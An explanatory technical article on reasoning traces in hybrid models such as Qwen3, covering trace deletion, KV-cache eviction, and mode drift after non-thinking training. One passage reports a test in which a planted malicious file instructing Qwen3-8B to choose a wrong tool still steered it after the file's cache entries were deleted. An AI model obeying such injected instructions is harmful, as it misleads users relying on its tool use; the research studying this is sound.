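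Rereading is closer to a real control. The researcher deletes the trace from the text and submits what is left as a new prompt, and the software computes every hidden state from scratch. If the researcher deletes the answer too, only the question and an empty block remain, and the model answers from $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$. That is exactly the thinking-off condition, so there was no reason to generate the trace in the first place. (The empty block has to stay. Without it, Qwen3's prompt is the thinking prompt again.)

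If part of the answer remains, the trace can still affect what follows. Suppose the model found in its trace that 17 × 24 is 408 and began its answer with "17 × 24 = 408, because". After the deletion, the model only has to explain a result that it can already read. If *b* is the continuation, its probability is

$$\sum_{r,\,a} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)\, p(b \mid x, \varnothing, a)$$

In a real non-thinking run, $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$ replaces the sum over traces. The last factor is the same in both cases, but the answers come from different distributions. With the invented figures above, 78 percent of the reread texts would start from a correct answer, compared with 40 percent of the non-thinking ones.

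### What stays in the KV cache

Eviction removes the stored keys and values of some tokens and keeps the rest. Engineers use it to save memory during long generations. It is the worst control of the four operations because the model continues to use stored vectors that no longer match the remaining text.

The reason becomes clear from following one token up through the layers. Token *i* enters the model as a vector $h_i^{(0)}$ that depends only on which token it is. Each layer ℓ computes a key and a value from the vector below it, and then a new vector:

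$$k_i^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad v_i^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F^{(\ell)}\Big(h_i^{(\ell-1)},\ \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)} v_j^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

The matrices *W* are weights, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*, and *F* is the rest of the layer. The model also adjusts each key for the token's position. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the same recursion, in which each layer builds a token's state from the layer below and the cached history.

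Now take an answer token that the model wrote after a trace:

1. In the first layer, its key and value depend only on the token and its position. They would be the same without the trace, apart from the position.
2. The attention sum in that layer runs over all earlier tokens, including those of the trace. The vector $h_i^{(1)}$ therefore contains a share of the trace.
3. The second layer computes its key and value from $h_i^{(1)}$, so these stored entries already carry information from the trace.
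4. Every higher layer repeats the process. The trace tokens' own values now reflect the reasoning that came before them, so the answer token can take in intermediate results as well as single words.

In a model with 36 layers, the trace affects this answer token's cache entries in all but one layer, and evicting the trace leaves those 35 layers of entries unchanged. The trace's influence can't simply be subtracted from them afterwards because, as *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) points out, once a layer has computed its attention output, the contributions of single entries are mixed together and cannot be separated.

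Even if the trace is evicted before the answer begins, it can still influence the answer. The closing thinking tag and the blank line after it come after the trace, so if the model has already processed them, their stored entries depend on the whole trace, and the answer can attend to those entries.

Eviction can even make the contaminated entries more influential. *PeekKV* (2026) derives what happens in one layer when the software evicts a token that was receiving a share $\alpha_j$ of the attention. The other keys and the query stay the same, so every remaining share grows by the same factor:

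$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

When a whole trace is evicted, $\alpha_j$ becomes the total attention on its tokens. Suppose a new token places 60 percent of its attention on the trace, 30 percent on the question and 10 percent on the answer so far. After eviction, the question gets 75 percent and the earlier answer tokens, which still contain information from the trace, get 25 percent.

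Complete eviction is impossible in some recent models, such as Qwen3.8-27B. By the end of a reasoning trace, most of that model's layers have merged the trace into a running summary, which has no separate trace entries to evict.

### Measured failures of cache deletion

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a processed text into a prefix *p*, a span to erase *e* and a suffix *s*. The cache for *p* stays valid when *e* is deleted, because tokens don't attend to later tokens. The cache for *s* doesn't, because the model computed it while attending to *e*, so the entries for *s* within $KV(p \oplus e \oplus s)$ differ from those within $KV(p \oplus s)$, where ⊕ joins texts. The erased span can therefore affect later tokens directly, through its own entries, and indirectly, through the entries of the suffix. Evicting the span's entries removes only the direct effect. The exact remedy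 is to keep the cache for *p* and process *s* again.

The team tested several shortcuts on two kinds of task. In the search task, they hid two sentences in a long text, each giving a different number for the same keyword. After the model had processed everything, they erased the earlier sentence, and the model had to report the remaining number. The other task used questions about long documents into which the team had inserted a misleading passage. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MuSiQue is one of the three question sets.

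| Method | Search, 1,000 tokens | Search, 32,000 tokens | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the whole suffix again | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the entries and shift the rest | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Tell the model to ignore the span | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Reprocess the first 15 percent of the suffix | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| *KVEraser*'s learned replacement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The second method is the obvious way to delete a trace from the cache. It removes the span's entries, moves the later ones up and corrects their positions. It almost never gave the right result in the search task. Full reprocessing has a perfect MuSiQue score by design, because the test includes only questions that the model could answer without the misleading passage.

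Some of the search failures look more like the result of a damaged cache than a leak of the erased number. When the team inspected Qwen3-8B's errors on this task, they found that after deletion with shifting, the model often gave the correct number plus others that appeared in neither sentence. Either way, the result is unusable as a control, because damage would lower the score and a researcher would attribute the difference to thinking.

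Another of their tests gives much better evidence of a leak. The team inserted a malicious file containing an instruction for Qwen3-8B to pick a particular wrong tool, then deleted the file's entries from the cache and shifted the remaining entries. The model failed in 72 of 100 cases, and in 53 of those failures it chose the tool named in the deleted file. It could no longer attend to the file, but the entries of later tokens still carried the instruction.

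These experiments erased documents and instructions, not reasoning traces, but the model's layers process all tokens in the same way. How much information from an erased trace survives in the cache would depend on how much text follows the trace and how strongly that text drew on it.

*KVEraser* trains a small add-on to write replacement entries for the erased span, which counteract the contamination in the rest of the cache. This approximation avoids reprocessing a long suffix, which is slow. But a reasoning trace is usually long and the answer after it short. Reprocessing a few hundred answer tokens takes little compute, so an experimenter who wants to delete a trace has no good reason to edit the cache instead.

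### More reasoning after eviction

If the software evicts parts of a trace while the model is still writing it, the model may reason for longer. *SkipKV* (Tian, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024. The table shows results for R-KV, an earlier eviction method that discards tokens it scores as redundant or unimportant. Cache size is given as a share of the average length of a full answer.

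| Cache size with R-KV | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No eviction | 46.7 | 11,132 |
| 37 percent | 36.7 | 11,403 |
| 27 percent | 33.3 | 12,109 |
| 20 percent | 36.7 | 12,000 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of ten points is three problems, and the differences in length are modest. But the same team found longer outputs at every cache size on MATH-500. In one example, the model had to evaluate (1+2i)6 − 3i. Eviction left fragments of the correct answer, 6 + 9i, in the cache, and the model rechecked its result eight times over 1,517 tokens. The team suggests that the model writes the missing steps again, or that leftover fragments lead it to recheck a result it has already reached.

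Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, also found that eviction with a small cache can lengthen traces. Accuracy depended heavily on which tokens were evicted. With a cache limited to 128 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 72 percent of GSM8K problems under one eviction method and none under another, compared with 70 percent with the full cache. Eviction therefore can't be used to control how much a model thinks, because the same cache limit may preserve accuracy or reduce it to zero, and may make the model think more.

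*SkipKV*, the team's own method, shortens the output to between 7,988 and 9,228 tokens on the AIME problems, with accuracy of 50 percent or more. It evicts whole redundant sentences from the cache and adjusts the model's hidden states to discourage rechecking. With sentence eviction alone, outputs were slightly longer than with the full cache.

### Reasoning tokens as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why the timing of a deletion matters by comparing a reasoning trace to a whiteboard used by someone who loses all memory every ten seconds while solving a problem. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Anything that has to last must go on the board, perhaps in a private shorthand that an observer would misread.

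On this view, a reasoning trace is the state of a computation rather than an account of it. If $S_k$ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, with the randomness of sampling included in its input, each step is

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

One of the paper's examples is a process that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. By extension, stripping the reasoning from a transcript is like erasing the first five numbers after the process has written 42, which leaves the 42 in place. Switching thinking off is like never letting the process write those five numbers, so that it has to reach 42 in a single step and may fail.

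The framework supports the main argument well, but one of its claims does not hold after eviction. Levy and colleagues say that the tokens are the only carrier of information between steps, and that the KV cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from them. This is true in normal generation, where the cache is a function of the text. After *e* is evicted, the remaining text is $p \oplus s$, but the cache entries for *s* were computed from $p \oplus e \oplus s$, so reprocessing the remaining text would not reproduce them. The model that followed a deleted file was using information that was no longer in its text, which means the cache was also carrying information between steps.

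*KV-PRM* (2026) argues that the cache is far richer than the decoded text. This is compatible with the framework because the claim is about information per position. A token is one choice from a vocabulary, whereas its cached entry is a set of long vectors that can summarise everything before it. A single entry can therefore hold much more than its token, even though the complete text can determine the whole cache. This is also why a few surviving entries can preserve so much of an evicted trace.

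The framework also doesn't show how much a given answer depends on its trace. Even if tokens are the only channel between steps, the model may make little use of them. On an easy question, it may find the answer within one step and write a trace that doesn't affect that answer. Measuring the dependence requires runs with the trace absent, or changed before the answer begins.

### Deleting traces from earlier turns

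Deleting earlier reasoning is routine in conversations. The original Qwen3 template strips traces from before the latest user turn, but the model can still think at the current one. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) keeps the task and all earlier reasoning, actions and observations in an agent's context at each turn, and the agent either reasons again before acting or acts directly. Whether the model reasons now and whether it can read earlier reasoning are therefore separate settings. An agent with thinking off at turn five may still read four old traces. If a researcher deletes those traces, the agent still reads the four actions it chose with their help. Only a conversation run without thinking from the first turn contains neither the traces nor actions influenced by them.

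*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied agents that had to keep track of a changing state, and separately varied whether they reasoned and whether they kept their earlier reasoning. In one condition, the agents reasoned at every turn but lost that reasoning before the next, and they still committed few violations. The researchers then took 400 saved decisions per model, rebuilt each prompt with more or less of the earlier replies, and had the model answer with or without new reasoning. When the model reasoned first, violations were rare and the earlier replies made little difference. When it didn't, keeping more of the earlier replies partly made up for the missing reasoning. Agents with a stripped history thus behaved like thinking agents because they still reasoned at every turn.

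On some tasks, however, deleting old traces ruins the result even though the model thinks at every turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested models as hosts of the word-guessing game. A model can choose a secret word in its trace, but if the software then deletes the trace, nothing in the conversation records the choice. The paper proves that no model can solve this problem using only the visible text. Suppose two secret words both fit the game so far, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. The model's reply depends only on the public history, which is the same in both cases, so one probability distribution would have to match two different correct replies.

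The researchers tested this by stopping each game after four turns and copying the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a specific word that would also fit. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. They ran 50 games per model and condition.

| Consistent games of Hangman (%) | Traces deleted | Traces kept |
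|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 |

These gaps of 70 to 92 points measure the value of remembering a trace. They don't measure the effect of thinking, because the models could think in both columns. A model with thinking off could do no better than the left column at keeping a hidden word, because it has nowhere private to store one.

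The evidence from ordinary tool tasks is mixed. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that keeping earlier traces raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 points on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by calling software functions. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same benchmark. Deleting the traces lowered Baichuan-M2-32B's score by 51.3 points and raised R1-Distill-14B's by 3.9, with the other models in between. The three Qwen3 models' scores changed by at most 3.1 points, and the only clear change among them was a small gain from deletion.

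The Qwen3 results in the second paper may reflect the set-up rather than the models. The software passed every request through the model's official chat template, and the original Qwen3 template automatically removes earlier traces. Unless the team changed the template, the model may have received the same prompt whether the experiment "kept" or "deleted" its old reasoning. This would explain why Qwen3-32B scored between 53.0 and 56.5 percent whether the experimenters deleted none, half or all of its traces. The paper's reference list still contains placeholder entries, which is another reason to repeat the experiment before relying on the large losses.

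### When removal is the right tool

Researchers should nearly always use a script to remove the reasoning trace before grading, because users receive the answer and the task's rules apply to the answer. They should run the same script in both modes. Removing the trace prevents false differences between the modes. For example, a thinking run might otherwise fail a length limit only because of its trace, while the non-thinking run passes.

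Deleting earlier reasoning also makes sense as a way to save context, if the conversation keeps the results that later turns need. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested this on office tasks with a fixed intermediate state. Deleting all earlier reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.81, and the agent then produced about four times as much new reasoning. Keeping only the latest trace did not lower the score. Once the agent had written its code to disk, deleting the reasoning left the score unchanged, though the agent still reasoned two and a half times as much as before. Deleting reasoning to save context may therefore lead the agent to generate more text.

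Deletion sometimes improves the answers. Models do much worse on school mathematics problems when the details arrive over several turns than when they get the whole problem at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the model's own earlier responses recovered part of this loss. In some of the cases where this helped, the model had invented a detail early on and kept building on it, or had carried forward a flawed argument that the problem was impossible. The experiment removed whole responses rather than only traces, but a wrong trace could mislead a model in the same way.

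A researcher may also want to know whether an answer stands without its trace. One way is to delete the trace, give a fresh run the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Another is to take an answer *a* that the model reached by thinking and calculate how much less likely it is after an empty block:

$$D = \log p(a \mid x, r) - \log p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$$

If *D* is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to give that answer without the trace, and if *D* is large, the answer depended heavily on the trace's contents. Finer versions of this test cut the trace short or substitute another one. None of these tests replaces comparing accuracy with thinking on and off, because *D* covers only answers that the model chose while thinking. With thinking off, it might have given a different answer that was also correct.

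## What the empty thinking block does inside the model, and how further training weakens it

Turning thinking off in Qwen3 adds an empty thinking block of four tokens before the answer, which may be several thousand tokens long. In the original Qwen3 models, a small number of attention heads attend to the block throughout the answer, which keeps the model in non-thinking mode. Further training can weaken this effect, even if every training example contains the empty block. The official switch then still adds the same four tokens, but the answers are closer to those the model gives with thinking on.

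Most of the evidence comes from *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, in which Zhu and colleagues studied Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B.

### Measuring the mode on fixed text

Thinking and non-thinking answers contain different words, so a difference between the model's hidden states in the two modes could come from the words or from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues ruled out the words by using the same text in both modes. They took the original model's non-thinking answers to 90 problems from AIME 2022 to 2024. They then ran the model on each answer twice, once after the thinking prompt and once after the non-thinking prompt, without generating any new text. The thinking prompt included the opening tag and a line break, so the answer appeared where the reasoning trace normally would.

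Let $\bar h(\theta, c, y)$ be the hidden state at a middle layer, averaged over all tokens of the fixed answers *y*, when a model with weights θ reads them after prompt *c*. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the think direction is

$$v = \bar h(\theta_0, c_{on}, y) - \bar h(\theta_0, c_{off}, y)$$

Now suppose that a change to the model, such as a blocked attention head or further training, moves its average hidden state in non-thinking mode by δ. The activation shift is the part of that movement that lies along *v*, measured in units of the full distance between the modes:

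$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \delta, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

An α of 0 means the change did not move the model toward thinking mode, and an α of 1 means it moved the model as far along *v* as switching thinking on does. α measures only movement along *v*, so it can be 1 even if the hidden states differ from those of thinking mode in other ways.

The other measure uses next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. If $p_{on}$ and $p_{off}$ are the original model's next-token distributions in the two modes and $p_X$ is its distribution in non-thinking mode after some change *X*, then

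$$R_{KL}(X) = 1 - \frac{KL(p_{on} \,\|\, p_X)}{KL(p_{on} \,\|\, p_{off})}$$

This percentage is how much the change narrows the gap between the two modes. At 100 percent, the model's predictions with thinking off match those with thinking on.

### The attention heads that read the block

Each attention layer contains several heads, which attend to earlier tokens separately. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total. In 91 percent of these heads, the answer tokens place less than 1 percent of their attention on the empty block. They place 10 percent or more there in only seven heads, including one in layer 4 where the share is 64 percent.

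Zhu and colleagues then stopped chosen heads from reading the block. They left the prompt unchanged, set the attention from answer tokens to the block's four tokens to zero, and rescaled the remaining attention to sum to one. They also tried deleting the block from the prompt.

| Change to the original model, thinking off | Qwen3-8B: α | Qwen3-8B: KL gap closed | Qwen3-1.7B: α | Qwen3-1.7B: KL gap closed |
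|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block deleted from the prompt | 1.03 | 93% | 1.08 | 92% |
| No head can read the block | 1.11 | 89% | 1.13 | 90% |
| The 5% of heads that attend to it most cannot | 0.78 | 72% | 0.66 | 77% |
| A random 5% of heads cannot | 0.03 | 3% | 0.02 | 3% |
| The 1% of heads that attend to it most cannot | 0.59 | 53% | 0.11 | 25% |

In Qwen3-8B, the top 5 percent of attention heads is 58 heads. Blocking them produces about three quarters of the effect of deleting the empty thinking block, while blocking 58 random heads does almost nothing. The signal is therefore concentrated in a small part of the network, though the top 1 percent of heads carries much less of it in the smallest model than in the largest.

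In the first row of the table, deleting the empty block leaves the ordinary thinking prompt, without an opening tag, and Qwen3 still moves the full distance toward thinking mode. The opening tag is evidently not needed for that, and the empty block seems to keep the model out of a state it would otherwise be in. This fits with Qwen3's training, which made thinking the default.

These measurements were made on fixed text, so they don't show that a model with the 58 heads blocked would write a reasoning trace or solve more problems. The KL figures also leave out the first token of the answer, because the model predicts it from the last token of the block, which the blocking does not affect. At that first token, the two modes' predictions barely overlap, with a divergence of 17 to 20 nats (the unit used for KL divergence here). At later tokens the divergence averages only 0.02 to 0.03 nats,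 since the earlier words of the answer largely determine what comes next. The 72 percent is therefore a share of a small difference per token, though such differences can add up over thousands of tokens.

### Reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode

Many research groups train hybrid models further with thinking off, because short answers take little compute to generate. Zhu and colleagues did this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote five answers to each of 256 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker graded the final results. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their problem and lowered the probability of those that scored below it. The reward did not depend on length or style, and every prompt ended with the empty block.

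After 67 steps of further training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off rose from 0.17 to 0.43 on the 90 AIME problems. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and it checked and revised its work far more often. The smaller models changed in the same way, but less.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length with thinking off, before training (tokens) | 2,700 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
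| Mean length with thinking off, after training (tokens) | 7,200 | 6,300 | 4,700 |
| Activation shift α after training | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the original model with thinking on | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

After training, Qwen3-8B's hidden states showed mode drift. On the same fixed answers and after the same empty block, they had moved more than halfway toward thinking mode along *v*. They had also moved about as far (0.58 of the length of *v*) in directions that α does not measure, so mode drift was only part of what training changed.

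To see what the training was moving the model toward, the team amplified the weight change it had produced. Training changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$, and the team multiplied $\Delta W$ by numbers greater than one without training any further. With $\Delta W$ tripled, accuracy with thinking off rose to 0.72, just below the 0.74 that the original model reaches with thinking on. No multiple exceeded 0.74. About half of the answers contained a closing thinking tag, although the template had already closed the block. The original model never wrote that tag in 1,260 non-thinking answers. The amplified models wrote it about where a reasoning trace would normally end, at a median of 91 percent of the way through the text, compared with 92 percent in real thinking mode.

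The team chose the multiples using the same 90 problems it used for testing, so 0.72 is probably somewhat too high. The tags are better evidence, because nothing in the reward encouraged the model to write them. They suggest the training restored a format the model had learned for thinking mode.

### Activation patching

Even if a model behaves more like its own thinking mode after further training, its higher accuracy may come from something else it learned during that training. Activation patching can test this. A researcher runs the model twice under different conditions, or runs two versions of it on the same tokens, and copies some hidden states from one run into the other. If the outcome changes, the copied states affect it. The patch can cover a whole layer, the output of one attention head, or certain directions within a hidden state, and it can apply to the prompt, the answer or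 both.

Zhu and colleagues patched eight directions per layer, which they call the think subspace. They chose these with the original model alone, by having it read its own non-thinking answers to 128 training problems after each prompt. One direction was the average difference between the two readings, and the other seven covered as much as possible of the remaining differences. If the columns of *Q* are these eight directions, the patch is

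$$h_{target} \leftarrow h_{target} + QQ^\top (h_{source} - h_{target})$$

The target model generates the answer while the source model processes the same tokens. At every position and in every layer except the last, the formula replaces the target's component within the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged.

The team patched the original model's values into the trained one, which undoes the change training made within the subspace, and patched the trained model's values into the original, which adds that change. Without a patch, accuracy in these runs was 0.411 for the trained model and 0.189 for the original, a gain of 0.222 from training.

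| Directions exchanged | Trained model with original values: accuracy | Share of the gain removed | Original model with trained values: accuracy | Share of the gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think subspace (8) | 0.244 | 75% | 0.300 | 50% |
| Directions of greatest variation (8) | 0.361 | 22% | 0.244 | 25% |
| Random directions (8) | 0.417 | −3% | 0.211 | 10% |
| Average difference only (1) | 0.361 | 22% | not reported | not reported |

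The team fixed the size of the subspace and chose the main comparison before seeing any AIME results, which guards against picking whichever subspace happened to work. That comparison, between the first two rows with original values in the trained model, showed a difference of 0.117, or about 21 of 180 answers, so the shares are rough. The directions of greatest variation also aren't a perfect control, because the two models may differ less along them, in which case patching them changes less. Even so, replacing eight of 4,096 directions removed most of the improvement and shortened the answers from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, which makes it hard to maintain that the drift was a side effect.

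The team also copied the output of single heads from the trained model into the original one and measured α on fixed text. One head in layer 18 of Qwen3-8B alone produced 44 percent of the trained model's shift in α. This head places a quarter of its attention on the empty block, the second-highest share of any head in the model. The percentages for different heads can't be summed, because the heads affect one another. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5 percent of heads that attend most to the block. Training therefore seems to have acted largely through the heads that had kept the model in non-thinking mode.

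### Why training favours the drift

The reward depends only on correctness, so it is not obvious why it should move the model toward thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the answers that GRPO reinforces. As a measure of how much an answer resembles thinking, they used the original model's own probabilities:

$$LLR(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid c_{on}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid c_{off}, y_{<t})\big]$$

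The score is high if the answer is more likely after the thinking prompt than after the non-thinking one. Among the original model's non-thinking answers to the same problem, correct ones ranked on average 3 percentile points higher on this score than wrong ones. One training step with the real rewards raised α by 0.0075. When the team shuffled the rewards among the answers to each problem, a step lowered α by 0.0022.

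A bias of 3 percentile points is small, but training applies it at every step. Answers that include checking are presumably right a little more often, so rewarding right answers also rewards checking, which the model is already well practised at.

Self-distillation causes the same drift more directly. The model generates an answer with thinking off, and a frozen copy of the model processes that answer with additional information in its prompt. Training then moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the copy's. In one popular version, the copy's prompt includes a reference solution, and the copy also has thinking on. Its developers credited the gains to the copy's access to the solution.

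Two groups measured the effect of the solution separately from that of the thinking mode. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a copy of the model with thinking on but without the solution raised non-thinking accuracy by 16 to 23 points on held-out tests in 4B and 8B models. When the copy also had the solution, the gain was 6 to 11 points. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, turning on the copy's thinking raised Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy by 17.3 points on average, while replacing the correct solution with one from another problem made almost no difference.

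The model and its copy start with the same weights. Without a solution in the prompt, they also read the same text except for the mode tokens, so the training target is the difference between the modes, much like the gap that $R_{KL}$ measures. If the model also trains with thinking on, the two prompts are identical and there is nothing to learn, as *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* points out.

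### Steering and counter-steering

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, asked how much of a gain from non-thinking training depends on the drift. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, after three kinds of training in non-thinking mode: GRPO, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and self-distillation. The models answered each of 120 competition problems 16 times.

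They treat the drift as a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Training can raise accuracy by moving the model toward thinking mode, or in some other way. Separating the two routes requires changing the weights and the position between the modes independently. Let $Y(\theta, m)$ be accuracy with thinking off, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $m$ is its average position along a direction from non-thinking to thinking. The original model has weights $\theta_0$ and position $m_0$, and the trained model has $\theta_1$ and $m_1$.

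The direction comes from each mode's own output. The researchers let the original model answer the problems in both modes, averaged the hidden states at layer 20 over the generated tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. If this difference is $v_{own}$, steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state of every token that the original model generates:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \gamma\, v_{own}$$

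Counter-steering subtracts from the trained model the same amount of $v_{own}$ that training added, which returns its average position to $m_0$. These two operations produce the outcomes that no ordinary run can. The four accuracies for Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO were as follows.

| Accuracy with thinking off | Original position | Trained position |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.178 | 0.273 (steered) |
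| Trained weights | 0.349 (counter-steered) | 0.472 |

The steered figure is interpolated between the doses the researchers tried. Steering with larger doses went well beyond it. With a dose of twice the distance between the modes, the original Qwen3-8B reached 0.451 with thinking off and no further training, compared with 0.557 with thinking on.

The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that counter-steering removes:

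$$\lambda = \frac{Y(\theta_1, m_1) - Y(\theta_1, m_0)}{Y(\theta_1, m_1) - Y(\theta_0, m_0)}$$

In this example, the ratio is (0.472 − 0.349) / (0.472 − 0.178), or 42 percent. Nine of the 15 trained versions both improved and moved toward thinking mode, with ratios from 42 to 79 percent. The ratio was near 50 percent for GRPO, near 60 percent for fine-tuning, and 79 percent for the one self-distilled model.

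Adding or subtracting a large vector could also change accuracy by disrupting the model, so the researchers repeated the tests with a reference axis that runs from the non-thinking answers to the solution the model writes after its trace, excluding the trace itself. Steering along this axis halved the length of Qwen3-8B's answers and slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.178 to 0.159. So the gains from steering require the part of the steering direction that comes from deliberation.

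The reference axis is a weaker control for counter-steering than it looks, because counter-steering subtracts whatever the model acquired along the chosen axis, and the two Qwen models had acquired almost nothing along this one. Only MiniCPM gives a real test. It had moved about half as far along the reference axis as along $v_{own}$. Removing the movement along the reference axis left its accuracy intact (0.451, compared with 0.436 before), whereas removing the movement along $v_{own}$ lowered it to 0.304. Two other versions of MiniCPM had moved away from thinking mode and lost accuracy. Counter-steering moved them back toward it and raised their accuracy by nearly two points each, an increase that general damage would not produce.

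### What the leakage ratio assumes

The ratio depends on whether the calculation starts from the trained model, as counter-steering does, or from the original model. If it starts from the original model, the drift accounts for 0.273 − 0.178, which is only 32 percent of the gain. Liu and Honavar's figures for all nine versions give a range of 28 to 73 percent from this starting point. The two calculations would agree if a given movement along $v_{own}$ had the same effect with both sets of weights. When they disagree, λ counts the whole difference as leakage.

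It also assumes that the subtraction removes the drift without doing other harm. But counter-steering makes the models repeat themselves more. In the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, which has the highest ratio, the share of answers stuck in loops rose from 5 to 28 percent. Across the nine versions, 91 percent of the lost accuracy remained when the researchers counted only answers that ended normally, so loops explain little of the average. Still, the 79 percent is less reliable than the rest. The untrained Qwen3-8B had no training gain to lose, yet subtracting the full distance between the modes also lowered its accuracy, from 0.178 to 0.111.

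The ratio may also be too low, because a single direction may not capture all of the drift. Zhu and colleagues removed 22 percent of their gain with one direction and 75 percent with eight. Their methods and training differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable with λ, but they show how much the result can depend on the number of directions. So what remains after counter-steering may include more drift as well as new skill, as Liu and Honavar acknowledge.

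Finally, a high ratio can reflect a small gain rather than a large drift. Counter-steering lowered the score of the self-distilled Qwen3-8B by 12.1 points and that of the GRPO version by 12.3. The ratio is 79 percent for self-distillation and 42 percent for GRPO because self-distillation had improved the model by only 15 points, compared with 29 for GRPO.

### Which direction isolates the prompt

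The two studies both call their vector a difference between thinking and non-thinking, but they measure different things. Write $y_{off}$ for text from the non-thinking mode and $y_{on}$ for text from the thinking mode. At a given layer, with the original weights throughout, the direction from each mode's own output splits into two parts:

$$v_{own} = \underbrace{\bar h(c_{on}, y_{off}) - \bar h(c_{off}, y_{off})}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\bar h(c_{on}, y_{on}) - \bar h(c_{on}, y_{off})}_{\text{text}}$$

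The first part of $v_{own}$ is the think direction *v* from the fixed-text method. The second part comes from differences in the text the model wrote, including second thoughts and corrections. A model whose ordinary answers contain more of these will move along $v_{own}$ for that reason alone, regardless of how its attention heads process the empty block.

Liu and Honavar found that the text alone can shift the model's position along $v_{own}$. They steered the model while it wrote answers, then had it reread those answers without steering. The shift still appeared, even in layers below the one where they had added the vector.

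The fixed-text direction therefore isolates the prompt signal better, so it is the right choice for studying what the switch does inside the model. However, it places a non-thinking answer where the model would normally write a trace, so *v* may partly reflect the mismatch between prompt and text. The direction from each mode's own output avoids this mismatch and better describes how the modes differ in actual use.

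Both groups found that steering along the latter direction reproduces the style of thinking better than its accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues steered the original Qwen3-8B at half strength, it used reflective phrases as often as their trained model, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. GRPO had evidently taught the trained model more than to use reflective phrases.

### Drift or unlocked ability

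Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had seen the same kind of improvement earlier and welcomed it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B with thinking off because they wanted a model with strong abilities that its current behaviour did not show. After GRPO, it solved 93.9 percent of the MATH test set with thinking off, compared with 94.5 percent for the original model with thinking on. They describe the improvement as activating latent reasoning ability.

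Their results also suggest that drift depends on how the model learns. Training only on wrong answers, by making them less likely, worked as well as GRPO, reaching 94.0 percent. Training only on correct answers did not improve the model, and they attribute this to the training reinforcing whatever the model already does most. In the single-step test on Qwen3-8B described above, however, correct and wrong answers moved α toward thinking mode by similar amounts. One step on a larger model may be a poor guide to a whole training run, and nobody has measured α for these versions of Qwen3-4B.

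The two readings agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the improvement should count as progress, which depends on the comparison. The model is much better than it was in the old non-thinking mode, but little or no more accurate than it already was with thinking on. Liu and Honavar argue that an ability is hardly latent if a user can turn it on with a setting.

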